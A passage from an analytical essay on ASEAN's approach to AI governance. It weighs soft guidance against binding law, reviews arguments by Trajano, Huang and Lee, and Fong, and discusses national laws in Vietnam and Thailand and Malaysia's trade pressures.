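ASEAN has responded so far mainly with workshops, shared guidance and flexible deadlines. The new trade agreement lets countries that are ready start a project while others join later. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, told Cepeda that this lets ASEAN avoid moving at the pace of its slowest member. That is sensible if the alternative is waiting for everyone, but it doesn't by itself help the slowest members catch up.

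To help small firms, Kao announced a leaders' declaration on growth through AI, with an action plan, due for adoption at the November 2026 summit. He said it would help build talent and readiness. Fong was concerned about the cost of safeguards, which will become a bigger problem as small firms use more AI unless some of the money goes towards oversight.

### The dispute over binding rules

Trajano, a research fellow at a Singaporean university, argues that ASEAN's soft approach has helped the region digitalise but that growing risks now call for enforceable rules. People already use AI to make deepfakes during elections, and they can exploit the lack of binding law. In Trajano's view, ASEAN's commitment to human-centric AI requires it to protect people from this. Trajano accepts that ASEAN has no parliament to pass such rules, and so wants Singapore to legislate first and the other members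 to align with it. Trajano adds that clear law would make the region more trustworthy and attract investment.

Vietnam passed an AI law three months after the brief appeared, although Trajano had described its AI governance as fragmented and its infrastructure as patchy. Singapore, which the brief describes as ready, still relied on voluntary frameworks in early 2026. Capacity therefore doesn't explain why Vietnam legislated before Singapore, and political choice seems to matter at least as much.

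The investment argument is also weak. Trajano offers no evidence that AI laws attract investors, and elsewhere in the brief credits Singapore's light rules with keeping the country competitive and making international partnerships easier. The point about deepfakes is stronger, though addressing them may not require a general AI law. The Philippines responded to deepfakes around its midterm elections with a resolution that requires transparency about AI in campaigns.

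Eunice Huang and Josh Lee Kok Thong take the other side in an article for LawTech.Asia. They argue that the two ASEAN guides, which reflect local economic, social and cultural conditions, already give governments in the region a good basis for national policy. The EU AI Act, by contrast, comes from a very different setting. If governments build on the same guides, their rules will fit together and companies will be able to work across borders more easily. Huang and Lee don't treat the guides as sufficient, since each country still has to adapt them to its own laws and can borrow useful ideas from abroad.

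Huang heads AI policy for Google in the Asia-Pacific region, though she writes in a personal capacity. Google would have to comply with any binding rules, which is a reason to examine her argument closely but not to dismiss it.

Brunei's experience supports them, and Thailand's does in part. Thai officials began drafting a law in 2023 with the EU AI Act as a template, made little progress for two years, and later explained that the text needed adapting to local circumstances. The draft now lets regulators in each sector decide which uses are high-risk. But Thailand is still trying to write a law, and Vietnam went ahead with one that borrows from the EU, South Korea and Japan. Both governments evidently wanted something that the ASEAN guides don't provide.

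Huang and Lee's biggest omission is enforcement. They explain why a government might use the guides, but not what should happen when a company ignores them. Their contrast between local and foreign models is also too sharp, because ASEAN drew on European ethics guidelines when it wrote the original guide.

Fong's 2026 article takes a middle position. She sees governments adding soft law on AI to binding "baseline" statutes, chiefly on data protection and cybersecurity. She also discusses making data protection authorities the main AI regulators, as European data protection officials have encouraged. These authorities know how to investigate data misuse, but they would have to learn to supervise the rest of an AI system and to work with consumer and competition regulators. She thinks Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are best placed to try this approach.

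The pattern fits Singapore, Malaysia and Brunei well, and Indonesia if its regulation turns out as planned. It is a poor fit for Vietnam, which has made the AI rules themselves binding, and for Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste, which lack one of the baseline statutes. Those three would probably benefit more from a data protection law than from a debate about whether AI guidance should be compulsory.

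The signing of the digital trade agreement weakens the argument that ASEAN can't agree on binding rules. The agreement took just over three years, and members accepted it partly because they could move at different speeds. The same approach might work for AI, although a reluctant government is more likely to accept an agreement that promises cheaper trade than one that mostly adds obligations.

Ngo warned in 2024 that rivalry between outside powers could pull ASEAN's approach in different directions, and Fong gives a recent example. In May 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In October it signed a trade agreement with the United States that discourages preferential economic cooperation with any country that jeopardises essential American interests. If Malaysia breaches those terms, American tariffs on its goods could return to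 24%.
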